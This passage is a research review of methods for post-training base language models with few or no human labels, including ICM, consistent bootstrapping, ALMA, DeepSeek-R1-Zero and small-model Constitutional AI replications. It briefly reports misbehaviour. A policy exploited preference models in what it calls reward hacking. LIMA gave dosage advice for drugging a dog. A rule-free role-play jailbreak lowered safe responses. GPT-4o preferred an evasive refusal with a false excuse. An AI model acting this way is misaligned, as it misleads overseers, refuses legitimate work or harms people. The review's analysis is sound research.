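For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM nearly matched the "golden" labels, which the benchmarks treat as correct. For Alpaca, the human labels are one person's choice per pair, while the test labels are a majority vote of four people. ICM therefore beat labels from single annotators rather than the best labels people can produce. Its lead of 2.5 points is also small for a test of 933 pairs, where sampling error alone is about 1.5 points for each figure.

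Without examples, the base models scored 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, even with Anthropic's HHH prompt. Contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that also needs no labels, looks for a direction in the model's internal activations along which a claim and its opposite get opposite values. It scored 67% on GSM8K but only 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca.

A fourth task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five hired annotators got about 60% right. ICM reached 79.7%, close to the 80.5% from golden labels. This result is the best evidence that the method can draw out an ability that human labellers lack. Doing so was the main purpose of the research.

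Three further tests examined why ICM works. In the first, on TruthfulQA with the 8B model, starting the search from eight labels that were all wrong lowered the final accuracy only moderately, because the search can revisit them.

The second experiment compared ICM's labels with golden labels that had enough random errors added to match ICM's accuracy. ICM's labels worked much better as examples, probably because ICM's mistakes fall on items the model misunderstands anyway, while random errors also mislabel clear cases.

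In the third experiment, the researchers removed the contradiction rule. Performance fell moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended by giving every claim the same label, so the rule is essential for preference data.

### Simpler methods recover most of the gain

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether the elaborate search is necessary. On the same datasets, it measured how much each method closed the gap between the base model's score without examples and its score with golden labels. If those scores are 50% and 70%, a method that scores 66% closes 80% of the gap.

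Examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of a prompt with golden labels. As in Min and colleagues' tests, the examples helped mainly by showing the format. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels, compared with 68% with golden ones.

The best simple method, consistent bootstrapping, closed 83 to 100% of the gap with prompting, and 91 to 99% with fine-tuning. It works as follows:

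1. The base model labels a random subset of the items without examples.
2. The software removes contradictions. For two opposite claims, it marks as true the one that the model rates more likely to be true, and marks the other as false.
3. Eight of these items, half true and half false, become the examples for labelling a new subset.
4. The software removes contradictions again and repeats the process with more examples, up to 128.

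Step 2 cancels a general lean towards "True", much as judging a pair in both orders cancels a lean towards one letter.

Bootstrapping also takes far less compute. ICM recomputes the probability of every existing label whenever it considers a new one, so its compute grows with the square of the dataset's size. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 items with ICM, using Llama 3.1 70B on four high-end GPUs, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

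They also failed to reproduce ICM with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 items. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and ended near 60%. A developer without correct labels to measure accuracy against would not know when to stop the search. Other researchers told them about similar problems.

The original prompts also mistakenly ended with a space. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so after a separate space the model is likely to predict a number. Removing the space improved accuracy a little when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had randomly labelled examples. Part of ICM's apparent lead over the plain base model was therefore due to this formatting mistake.

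In comments on the forum post announcing *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the mentor of the follow-up project doubted that mutual predictability is "load-bearing". Another commenter, who was replicating the method, thought that the contradiction rule and the word naming the concept, such as "helpfulness", mattered more. Predictability may still matter, since bootstrapping also chooses each new label by its fit with earlier ones. But a few rounds of prompting do nearly as well as the full search, so there is little reason to run it.

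None of these methods replaces a large set of good labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, training on golden labels improved results by around 10 points. The simple methods mostly did not improve, and some runs collapsed to 50 to 55% within two passes through the data. Labelling everything once before training prevented the collapse but brought no improvement. The study did not test ICM at this size.

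### Contamination and a leak

GSM8K and TruthfulQA appeared in 2021, so Llama 3.1's pretraining data may include their answers. Wen and colleagues could not check this, but they give several reasons to worry less. The base models scored near chance without examples, and the tasks had a new true-or-false format. Other research had also found that Llama models don't improve on benchmarks when their training rewards are random, while Qwen models do, which is a sign of leaked data.

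The first reason is weak because, if one randomly labelled example can raise a model's score sharply, a low score without examples is poor evidence about what the model has memorised. Contamination could explain why a model recognises a correct answer to a TruthfulQA question, but not how the search finds good labels without information about which ones are right.

Shrivastava and colleagues found a more definite problem with TruthfulQA, where the contradiction rule used the correct labels to decide which answers had to agree. For a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, the dataset lists London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg among the answers. All four are wrong, so the rule forced them to share a label. A model that knows Rome is a capital can then label the other three correctly without knowing anything about them. The 90.9% on TruthfulQA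 is therefore probably too high, though accuracy fell only moderately without the rule, which suggests that the leak explains only part of the result. The rule for Alpaca uses no correct labels, so the result on preferences doesn't have this flaw.

### An assistant without human preference labels

The benchmarks test labels one dataset at a time. To see whether such labels can produce an assistant, Wen and colleagues had the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet judge which response in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They fine-tuned the same model on these labels to make a preference model, then used it to train an assistant through 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and instruction following. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a preference model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

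The examples in this data could run to thousands of tokens, too many to fit a large labelled set into one prompt. The researchers therefore used a different algorithm:

1. The base model labels every pair, and the software resolves contradictions in favour of the more confident verdict.
2. The software divides the data into several parts. For each part, a copy of the model fine-tuned on all the others assigns new labels.
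3. The software resolves contradictions again, merges the parts and repeats the process.

This keeps the idea that labels should predict one another, but drops the annealing and the score $U$. It also starts with the model's guesses for the whole dataset, although the original search got stuck when it started that way. The result is therefore better evidence for consistent self-training than for the original ICM algorithm.

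The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one without human preference labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were especially good on mathematics and code, where answers are more clearly right or wrong.

The scores came from the production preference model for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure agreement with Anthropic's existing standard. The preference model may also share biases with the other Claude model that labelled the training data. A comparison by human raters would be more convincing.

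The preference model trained without human labels was worse at judging fixed pairs of responses than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. It averaged 79% on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether preference models choose the better response. Much of the difference came from two hard parts, one on chat and one on mathematics, where the model trained on human labels scored 66% and most other preference models were near chance. However, a model trained on only 512 human labels scored 6% lower than the one trained on 5,000 ICM labels, so ICM is most useful when human labels are scarce.

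Wen and colleagues reported an earlier run in the June 2025 version of the paper. They used Claude 3 Haiku to label 6,000 pairs by ICM and a first preference model to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000, then trained a Claude 3.5 Haiku base model for 20,000 episodes. The assistant won 60% of comparisons against its counterpart trained with human labels, again according to a production preference model. Both experimental assistants were much weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of comparisons against the one trained with human labels.

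Neither run was necessarily strict, because the pairs came from Anthropic's production data and existing assistants may have written many of the responses. Both runs did, however, omit human judgments of which response was better.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and declared that poem better. They then asked Llama 70B which poem was better without revealing the rule, and ICM did no better than chance.

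The researchers say the preference was not "salient" to the model. A salient concept is one the model readily uses to sort the items it is given. Llama's notion of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Once enough labels followed the sun rule, the model could probably have predicted the rest, but the same is true of rules about rhyme or length, and nothing in the question or the model's own taste favored the sun rule.

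Without a clear question, ICM may sort examples by any distinction that stands out. The commenter who replicated the method also used it to label a set of moral dilemmas, then asked the model to explain the labels. The model described one group as restraint and adherence to principle, and the other as assertive risk-taking for a moral end. Both are recognisable attitudes, but the commenter hadn't asked for the dilemmas to be sorted that way.

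ICM is better suited to a constitution than to the hidden sun rule, because a constitution's preferences are written down. Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM to label which response follows a principle more closely, then training as in Constitutional AI. If a principle required poems to mention the sun, a base model could look for the word. ICM can therefore handle an unusual rule if people can write it down and the model understands its terms.

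ICM can't supply a preference that nobody has expressed, or a private meaning for a common word. If a company's constitution uses "respectful" to mean blunt and brief, ICM is likely to return labels for ordinary politeness, since those labels would predict one another very well. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's blog, Wen and colleagues accept that the method gives limited control over the result. They still want people to write the constitution and check the model's interpretation.

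### When another feature stands out more

Even a clearly stated question may not be enough. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested bootstrapping and several methods based on internal activations, using base models and datasets with two competing features. It did not test ICM.

One dataset contained public statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, bootstrapping and nearly all the other methods produced labels that matched political leaning better. In another test, the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than 5 points,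 and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because these features were less salient to the models.

A principle that requires accuracy could fail in the same way if the more accurate response is also less friendly. The developer would see coherent labels and no sign of trouble. Canavan and colleagues call such failures silent, because people are most likely to use these methods where they have no correct labels for comparison.

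They also found that the methods were about as confident on contested political claims as on mathematics. In preference data, the equivalent of a contested claim is a pair that the principle doesn't apply to or leaves tied. ICM still gives such a pair a definite label. Dropping pairs with weak preferences would help only if the model is less confident about these pairs than about the ones the principle decides.

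### Moral judgments and group values

Which principles are salient enough? Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral judgments with four base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On about 2,000 everyday judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, the labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Results on ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral theory, were less even:

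| Kind of judgment | Base model | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy of ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Common sense | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Utilitarian | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarian | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarian | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |

Each utilitarian item is a pair of experiences, and the label marks which one is more pleasant. In one pair, the same game of hide-and-seek ends with a little brother delighted in one version and napping without whining in the other. Small models labelled such comparisons only modestly better than chance. A constitution that requires an assistant to weigh consequences may therefore need a larger model than one that rules out plainly bad behaviour.

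Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM reduced the error rate on statements about the human rights of different groups from 12% to 4.1%. This result is harder to interpret because the test measures how consistently a model affirms the rights. Labeling every statement "True" would produce a perfect score, and ICM is prone to this degenerate solution.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) studies preferences that differ between groups. A base model labelled survey answers as a person from a given country or political party might, and the labelled answers became examples for an instruction-tuned model. With Llama 3.1 70B, predictions of national opinions were about as accurate using ICM's examples (71.7%) as using real survey answers (71.2%). Equally accurate but less coherent labels did about 8 points worse, which supports the result of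 Wen and colleagues' test with random errors. OLMo-3-7B, the smallest model from its family, was too weak, and ICM's examples made its predictions worse on three of four datasets.

Their searches evidently worked better than those of Shrivastava and colleagues. They ran each of their own searches from several random starts and used the labels from the highest-scoring run, which may have prevented a bad run from determining the result.

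The method did worst for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. Mahbub and colleagues attribute this to sparse pretraining data, which is plausible for the first two but hardly for Britain. For each country, they then filled in correct answers to four questions on which ICM was least certain and ran the search again with those answers fixed. Accuracy reached 70% for Nigeria and 76% for Britain, compared with 42% and 61% when they chose the four questions at random.

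The same fix could work for an unusual constitution. Its writers would judge the few pairs where the base model's labels fit together worst, and the search would have to fit the other labels to those judgments. This would miss any principle that the model misinterprets with high confidence, because the affected pairs would look certain, so the writers should also check a random sample of pairs.

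## How large a supervised stage is needed: ALMA and reinforcement learning from the base model

When both responses in a pair come from a raw base model, even a good judge may only be able to pick the less bad one, so most pipelines begin with a supervised stage. Published pipelines have used anywhere from zero to several thousand demonstrations, and *Constitutional AI from Base Models* used six.

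### The chance that a group contains a good answer

Suppose a model gives an acceptable answer to a prompt with probability $p$, and the developer samples $G$ answers independently. The chance that at least one is acceptable is

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

The group sizes in this table come from three of the pipelines below:

| Acceptable answers | 4 samples | 16 samples | 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 18% |
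| 1% | 4% | 15% | 87% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% | over 99.9% |

Reinforcement learning stalls when most groups contain no acceptable answer. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows why. For each question, the model writes $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and response $i$ gets the advantage

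$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one of 16 responses is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right one has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one has −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek used 32 questions per training step. With $p$ at 1%, about five of them would teach the model something. With $p$ at 0.1%, it would be about one question every two steps.

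A warm start that raises $p$ from 1% to 10% therefore makes more than five times as many groups useful. In practice, the situation is somewhat better than the formula implies, because $p$ varies between prompts and the model can learn from the easy ones first. A preference model also gives graded scores, so even a group of 16 bad responses can be ranked. But a preference model trained only on proper answers may rank broken ones poorly.

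### ALMA: 5,000 demonstrations and 4,000 scores

Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024), in *ALMA*, tried to bring Llama 3 8B Base up to the level of Meta's own instruction-tuned version, which had learned from millions of human annotations. They used 5,000 demonstrations and 4,000 responses with human scores. The procedure was:

1. **Warm start.** They fine-tuned the base model on the 5,000 demonstrations twice, with different random seeds, which gave two checkpoints.
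2. **Prompts.** The base model read three to five of the seed prompts and wrote a new one, as in Self-Instruct, until there were 100 million. Most were ordinary requests, such as planning a three-day trip to Seattle. To include more long and specialised ones, the software sorted the prompts into a million clusters by the base model's internal representations. Each round used one new prompt from each of 50,000 clusters.
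3. **Responses.** The two warm-start checkpoints and the latest model together wrote 200 responses to each prompt.
4. **Selection.** A judge scored all 200, and the software kept the best.
5. **Retraining.** The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the demonstrations and the selected responses from every round so far. They then returned to step 2 for new prompts.

Ten rounds required about 100 million responses and kept 512 H100 GPUs busy for about five days.

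The judge was the same base model, fine-tuned on human scores from 0 to 10. With 200 responses to compare, many would tie at 9. Yasunaga and colleagues therefore averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as Lee and colleagues had done with PaLM 2. They also had the judge score 20,000 synthetic responses and trained it further on its own scores, which they call self-distillation. These are accuracies on RewardBench:

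| Judge | All parts | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with three examples, whole-number scores | 49.2% | 37.2% | 44.7% |
| Fine-tuned, whole-number scores | 66.9% | 35.7% | 70.3% |
| Fine-tuned, averaged scores | 84.6% | 55.0% | 88.9% |
| The same after self-distillation | 86.3% | 53.7% | 92.4% |

Accuracies well below 50% suggest that ties counted as errors, so much of the gain from averaging may come from breaking ties. Yasunaga and colleagues did not test averaged scores from the base model without fine-tuning, so the table can't show how many of the 4,000 human scores the judge needed. Self-distillation helped only on reasoning.

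The finished assistant came very close to its target. GPT-4o and Armo, an open preference model, graded responses to five sets of requests. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for response length.

| Model | GPT-4o grade | Armo grade | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base with three examples | 4.00 | 3.95 | 1.1% |
| After the warm start | 7.94 | 7.78 | not reported |
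| After ten more rounds | 8.22 | 8.34 | 22.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8.25 | 8.41 | 22.9% |

The warm start raised the score by 3.94 points, as graded by GPT-4o, and the ten rounds with 100 million samples raised it by 0.28. But the base model's starting score of 3.58 on MT-Bench looks low. It is well below what Zhao and colleagues got from the similar Llama 3.1 8B with URIAL's prompt. A better prompt would have raised the base model's score, so the demonstrations would have added less.

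The other ablations show small effects. Drawing prompts from clusters instead of at random raised the Armo grade from 7.79 to 7.89. In the third round, sampling from all three checkpoints gave 7.55 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.53 for the latest model alone. Yasunaga and colleagues think the warm-start checkpoints also prevented invented facts on science questions, but the scores there differed only slightly (8.32 against 8.26), and the benchmark has only 80 problems. DPO worked about as well as fine-tuning on the best response, scoring 7.99 against 7.89 after one round and 8.16 against 8.20 after five. DPO worked best when the top response was paired with a random one rather than the worst.

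### Who wrote the 5,000 demonstrations

ALMA's 5,000 demonstrations came from the Daring Anteater collection. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), which introduced the collection, existing assistants generated about 93% of its conversations, mainly Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and an earlier aligned version of Nemotron-4 340B. If the 5,000 are typical of the collection, assistants generated about 4,650 of them, yet Yasunaga and colleagues say that ALMA involves no distillation from outside models.

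ALMA is therefore a mixed pipeline, and its largest gain came from the stage that copied existing assistants. The researchers also used Armo's grades to choose their settings, and *HelpSteer2* lists Armo among the preference models trained on data from GPT-4. ALMA shows that a small model can improve on a modest warm start over many rounds, but not that 5,000 demonstrations are necessary, because the researchers left smaller amounts to future work. They also left most questions of safety to future work.

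ALMA builds on *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which Yuan, Pang and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written demonstrations and 1,630 examples of judging responses. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt, scored them out of 5, and was trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Two rounds raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its agreement with human rankings from 78.7% to 81.7%. However, its average response grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and these win rates are not corrected for length. The model improved less at mathematics, coding and reasoning than at other subjects, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later described this family of methods as poor at mathematics. Fine-tuning on good responses alone did not help, although it worked for ALMA, perhaps because the best of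 200 responses is much better than the best of four. In the main experiment, Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the new prompts, so an existing assistant contributed here too.

### A thousand demonstrations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on only 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and added 50 from a collection of language tasks. Human raters found the resulting model's response at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of comparisons and GPT-4's in 43%. The researchers also examined 50 responses themselves and judged that half were excellent and six failed to do what the user had asked.

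In tests with the 7B version of LLaMA, using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not change the grades ChatGPT gave the model's answers. Filtering the examples for quality raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Varied questions from Stack Exchange also worked better than the same number of wikiHow articles, whose titles are all how-to questions.

With so few examples, the model's behaviour depends heavily on which situations they cover. The 1,000 demonstrations contained no multi-turn conversations, and LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in live tests. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations, it failed on only one of 46. The data also included 13 harmful or toxic requests answered with full or partial refusals. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test requests, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user wanted to drug a neighbour's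 barking dog, it recommended Benadryl and explained the dosage.

The 7B model trained more stably with at least 2,000 examples, so 1,000 may be too few for a small base model. As training went on, LIMA became worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange text, which usually indicates overfitting, but its responses improved. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose the final checkpoint by hand, using 50 development prompts.

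### Answers without questions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested whether a warm start has to teach a model how answers relate to requests. They fine-tuned base models on LIMA's responses with the requests left blank. In other experiments, they kept the requests but trained on a single narrow task. They compared each result with the same base model fine-tuned on all 1,030 of LIMA's requests and responses, so 50% would mean equal quality:

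| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's responses without the requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Before instruction tuning, Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the right response to a request than to a response to a different request in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after tuning. The base model can already match responses to requests, but it gives most of its probability to text that isn't a response. Training on responses of almost any kind corrects much of this.

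The narrow training also affected answers to unrelated questions. The model trained on mathematics problems ended them with four hash signs and a number, which is how that dataset marks a solution. The model trained on chess games answered nearly everything with a chess game, perhaps because chess openings are so predictable.

Hewitt and colleagues then got a similar effect with no training at all. They multiplied the base model's probability for each next token $w$ after text $x$ by a second probability from three handwritten rules:

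$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\mathrm{base}}(w \mid x)\,p_{\mathrm{rules}}(w \mid x)$$

One rule makes the response more likely to end as it gets longer. Another penalises tokens that the response already contains. The last raises or lowers the scores of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it makes "I" and "should" less likely because the base model often used them to begin a needless refusal. With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as after the best narrow training. Without the rule about ending, it won 10.4%.

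Developers may have included instruction data in Llama 2's pretraining, which would make these results less surprising. Hewitt and colleagues therefore also tested OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included any, and got similar results. The rules could be useful in a strict pipeline because a base model can use them to write its own first demonstrations. Hewitt and colleagues did not train on such demonstrations, and with a win rate of 24%, many of the answers would need filtering.

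### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: no demonstrations

DeepSeek skipped the warm start for R1-Zero, a precursor of R1. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, received a fixed prompt describing a conversation in which an assistant reasons and then answers, with tags around each part. The rewards were rule-based. A program compared mathematical answers with the known solution and ran code against tests, and the model earned a further reward for using the tags. DeepSeek avoided preference models for these tasks because the model being trained learned to exploit them.

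Accuracy on AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. The starting accuracy helps explain why a warm start wasn't needed. If all problems were equally hard, a group of 16 attempts at that accuracy would contain at least one correct answer 93% of the time.

R1-Zero was a poor assistant, however. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, since the reward covered only the final answer and the tags. DeepSeek therefore started again from the base model with a few thousand demonstrations of readable, conversational reasoning. The results after this warm start, before any further reinforcement learning, show what the demonstrations changed:

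| Test | R1-Zero | Base model after the warm start | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 87.6% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |

Some of the demonstrations came from R1-Zero, so a model trained without demonstrations can help produce the warm-start data for its successor. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek filtered R1-Zero's output and had human annotators correct it, but has not disclosed the exact make-up of the dataset.

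The final R1 needed much more than this. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. A later supervised round used about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). For general requests, DeepSeek used rewards from a preference model trained on 66,000 pairs labeled by DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model. It used these rewards only for the last 400 steps because longer training with them risked reward hacking.

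R1 is therefore a mixed pipeline. R1-Zero used no outside model's responses or preferences, but it depended on problems with checkable answers, which most requests to an assistant don't have.

### Chat ability straight from the base model

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, extended DeepSeek's approach to ordinary requests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 7,500 prompts from real users. A preference model scored the responses, and the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Some runs began directly from the base model with a fixed prompt, and others had a warm start on about 6,000 demonstrations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores below are averages over three chat benchmarks, one of which allows negative scores:

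| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with the prompt | −28.7 | −20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only, no written reasoning | 9.8 | 23.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only, with reasoning | 15.6 | 29.0 |
| Warm start only, with reasoning | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| Warm start, then reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 35.4 | 34.7 |
| Official instruction-tuned version | 10.1 | 23.1 |

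Without demonstrations, both models beat their official instruction-tuned versions on chat. Across all seven benchmarks, though, which also tested factual knowledge and following exact instructions, Llama scored slightly below its official version (28.7 against 30.8). The warm start added another 20 points on chat for Llama but only about 6 for Qwen. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already tuned it more heavily for such benchmarks.

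The reward came from Skywork, an outside preference model trained on human preferences, so even the runs without demonstrations relied on human judgment. The choice of preference model mattered as much as the warm start. In the warm-started Llama run, replacing Skywork with the weaker Armo cut the chat score from 35.4 to 14.8, while using a newer version of Skywork raised it to 39.0.

A strict version would need a preference model trained on the base model's own labels. Alizadeh and colleagues tried something close to this for moral judgments. Their preference model, trained on ICM's labels, reached 71 to 75% accuracy on held-out judgments, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels. They used it for 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. These experiments did not test whether such a model could also teach general helpfulness to a base model with no warm start.

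### When the format breaks, and when the answers become too alike

Skipping the warm start is riskier when the output format is strict. *PEARL* (2026) trains models to turn written problems into mathematical optimisation problems, using a solver. When its researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward began to fall after about 60 steps because the model could not keep to the required format. They conclude that base models need a supervised warm start for this task. Their instruction-tuned models did about as well without a warm start as with one.

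A warm start can also make later learning harder. *PriFT* (2026) compares several kinds of supervised training on Qwen3-8B-Base, each followed by the same reinforcement learning. A variant called DFT produced a stronger initial model than ordinary SFT. Reinforcement learning then improved the SFT model substantially but the DFT model less, especially on Pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is correct. The paper's new method, PriFT, started strong and also improved well, reaching an average accuracy of 47.65% after reinforcement learning, about 5 points above the best alternative.

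Pass@16 measures what $1-(1-p)^{16}$ estimates, but it can be much lower than that estimate when $p$ is the model's average accuracy. If a model solves half the problems every time and never solves the others, its average accuracy and Pass@16 are both 50%, but the formula with $p = 0.5$ gives more than 99.9%. A developer choosing between warm-start checkpoints should therefore sample several answers to each prompt and measure both their average quality and how often at least one is good. The samples also show whether the answers differ enough to make useful preference pairs.

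## Constitutional AI on small open models: replications and their failures

Anthropic developed Constitutional AI on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Since 2024, researchers and hobbyists have tried it on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which one person can afford to train. Most of these projects relied on an existing assistant, and the one that came closest to a strict pipeline barely changed its model's behaviour.

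### Where each replication started

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), an early recipe, fine-tuned the base version of Mistral 7B. The official instruction-tuned version generated the answers, critiques and revisions, and the training data also included UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The model avoided harmful content on all ten test prompts, compared with five for a model trained without the revisions. When a jailbreak prompt told the models to play a character without rules, the figures fell to five and one. Adding revisions to the supervised data also raised the MT-Bench score slightly, from about 6.25 to 6.38. Hugging Face thinks this helpfulness came from the instruction-tuned model.

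In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B (presumably the base version, though the paper doesn't say) on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of answers written by GPT-4. The model had therefore already learned from an existing assistant before it critiqued and revised its own answers. GPT-4o made the preference judgments. *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang's 2026 course project at Stanford University, repeated the pipeline on cleaned data.

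Only *Constitutional AI from Base Models* started from a raw base model and used no outside model to write or judge its training data.

| Project | Model trained | Writer of the revisions | Source of the preference label | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | Revision beats original | About 21,300 |
| Zhang, first study | Llama 3 8B, tuned on GPT-4's answers | The same model | GPT-4o | 5,000 |
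| Zhang, follow-up | Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3 8B, cleaned by GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 9,844 |
| *Constitutional AI from Base Models* | Llama 3.2 3B, base | The same model | Revision beats original | 42 |

### Endless goodbyes

In the first study, Zhang fine-tuned the model on 10,000 revised answers to harmful requests. The model then answered such requests twice, GPT-4o picked the less harmful response under a random principle, and DPO trained on the choices. About 3% of pairs got no clear verdict and were left out. These are the scores of the model before and after the whole procedure:

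| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first answer | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The attacks came from HeX-PHI, a set of harmful requests, although the paper's abstract attributes them to MT-Bench. The abstract's 40.8% reduction in attack success is relative, and 42% of attacks still succeeded.

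The finished model also collapsed. At the end of an answer, it would repeatedly offer further help and wish the user a great day with a smiley. Zhang found repeated emojis in many of the revisions in the training data. In Zhang's account, the model learned from them to end answers with repetition, and applied the pattern to whole sentences.

That is plausible, because a language model tends to predict a third copy of a sentence after two. But Zhang did not count the faulty revisions or train a second model without them. Zhang also reports no scores for the model between the two stages, so the loops may have begun with DPO. A fault in how the training data marked the end of an answer could also cause loops.

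Zhang attributes the lower MT-Bench score to refusals of toxic questions, but MT-Bench consists of ordinary requests. More than four-fifths of the drop came from the follow-up questions. The collapse may explain much of it, because a first answer that ends in dozens of goodbyes is poor context for the second.

The paper concludes that small models struggle to improve themselves and that this ability emerges with size, but it can't show this because it tested only one model size. In Hugging Face's recipe, a 7B model wrote the revisions and another was trained on them, and Hugging Face didn't report endless repetition. Anthropic's 52B model overused comforting phrases after too much reinforcement learning. The quality of the revisions and the amount of training may matter as much as size.

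GPT-4o's judgments may have caused a different problem. One user asked which bank robbers in history had been the most effective. One response refused, claiming that the answer would take an immense amount of research. The other warned that robbery is a serious crime and shouldn't be celebrated. GPT-4o chose the refusal, although its excuse was false and the question was mostly about history. Training on enough choices like this would teach a model the evasiveness that Bai and colleagues had set out to remove.

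### What cleaning the data can fix

The follow-up tested the remedy the first study had proposed. GPT-4o-mini edited about 22,000 responses, reducing loops to a single sentence and removing emojis, stray foreign characters and unfinished endings. It was not allowed to add content or make a refusal stronger or weaker. Zhang cleaned the revisions first and then both responses in each preference pair, so that leftover repetition could not re-enter at the second stage.

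Training went smoothly. During DPO, the share of pairs on which the model favoured the preferred response rose from 32% to 68%. The low starting figure is probably an artefact, because all pairs are tied before training and the software appears to count ties as errors. The entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell only slightly, from 1.199 to 1.136, and Zhang calls the run "collapse-free".

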